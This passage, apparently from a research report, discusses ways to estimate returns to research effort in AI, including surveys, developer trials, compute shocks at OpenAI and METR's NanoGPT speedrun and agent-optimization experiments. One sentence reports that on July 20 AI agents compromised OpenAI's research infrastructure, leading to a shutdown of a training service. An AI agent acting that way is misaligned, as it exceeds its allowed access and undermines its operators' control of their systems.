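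Cunningham and colleagues propose varying both labor and computation, which would show how easily one can replace the other. Because they consider this expensive, they also suggest cheaper versions in which companies use AI labor in place of human labor, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation or both.

A survey would be fast but unreliable. METR (2026) criticized the sample size, question detail and framing of a survey in an Anthropic risk report, and noted that it had found it difficult in earlier research to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. More respondents would reduce random error, but would not correct a tendency they shared to overestimate progress.

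Trials with people have become harder to run as participants have come to rely on AI. In a trial comparing work with and without AI, METR (2026) found that more developers were unwilling to do half of their work without it, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most. Randomizing how much computation researchers get might cause fewer refusals, but they could still save promising ideas for periods with larger budgets.

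Accidental changes in research input could substitute for more years of data. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work with a class of models called Astra because of security concerns, and the computation allocated to Astra models in reinforcement learning fell by 59% in the following week. The cause was unrelated to how promising the research was, which would help in estimating r, but the change in total allocation was far too small to reveal an effect on progress. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the decline, which implies that total allocation fell by only about 2%.

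A larger interruption came on July 20, when OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training after agents compromised its research infrastructure. Training computation for reinforcement learning fell sharply. Even this interruption would be hard to use in an estimate, because teams also had to rebuild their workflows and many of the later Astra experiments tested safety measures. Researchers would also need a record of efficiency gains before and after it.

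### Returns to effort in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun produces efficiency gains more often than companies release models. In July 2026, METR estimated that each 1% improvement cost about $2,500. It based this partly on interviews with two prolific contributors, which implied about 16 hours of labor at $150 an hour. An AI model that judged the effort behind recent contributions gave a similar result.

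Changes over time in the effort needed for a 1% gain could provide an estimate of beta. If lambda is 1, the Jones law implies that this effort is proportional to A^beta. Training time fell from about 3 minutes in January 2025 to 86 seconds in March 2026, a 2.1-fold improvement. The effort per 1% gain should therefore have risen 2.1-fold if beta were 1, or 1.4-fold if beta were 0.5.

METR found that the effort behind each successful contribution and the average size of the gain both stayed fairly stable. Taken at face value, this implies a beta near zero and a very high r. METR called the stability somewhat surprising and warned that the true cost of labor could be much higher or lower. Because the estimates relied on two interviews and an AI judge, effort could easily double unnoticed. Effort per gain could also have risen if failed attempts became more common, and AI assistance may have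 held down the human hours needed for each success.

The speedrun therefore reduces errors in measuring efficiency and in matching gains to the effort behind them, but the effort figures are still rough and the contest covers only one small model. If contestants logged the hours and computation they used on every attempt, including failures, researchers could measure the effort behind each gain without relying on memory.

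AI agents make it possible to repeat part of this history. METR started six long optimization runs from the March 2026 record and compared the gains with its estimate of what people would have achieved for the same money. The better agents outperformed this estimate only at budgets of up to about $3,000. The apparent improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, as retests showed no gain over the starting version. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although METR judged only about 70% of the best models' contributions good enough to merge.

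Researchers could extend this method to estimate beta directly by giving identical agents the same budget, starting them from early and late speedrun records, and measuring how much smaller the gains from the later records were. Dozens of runs from each starting point would reduce random error within weeks. The main difficulty is that agents may have learned the later records during training, which would make progress from the early ones look too easy and the estimate of beta too high. METR also points out that, in recent records, other AI agents may already have made the improvements that agents find most easily.
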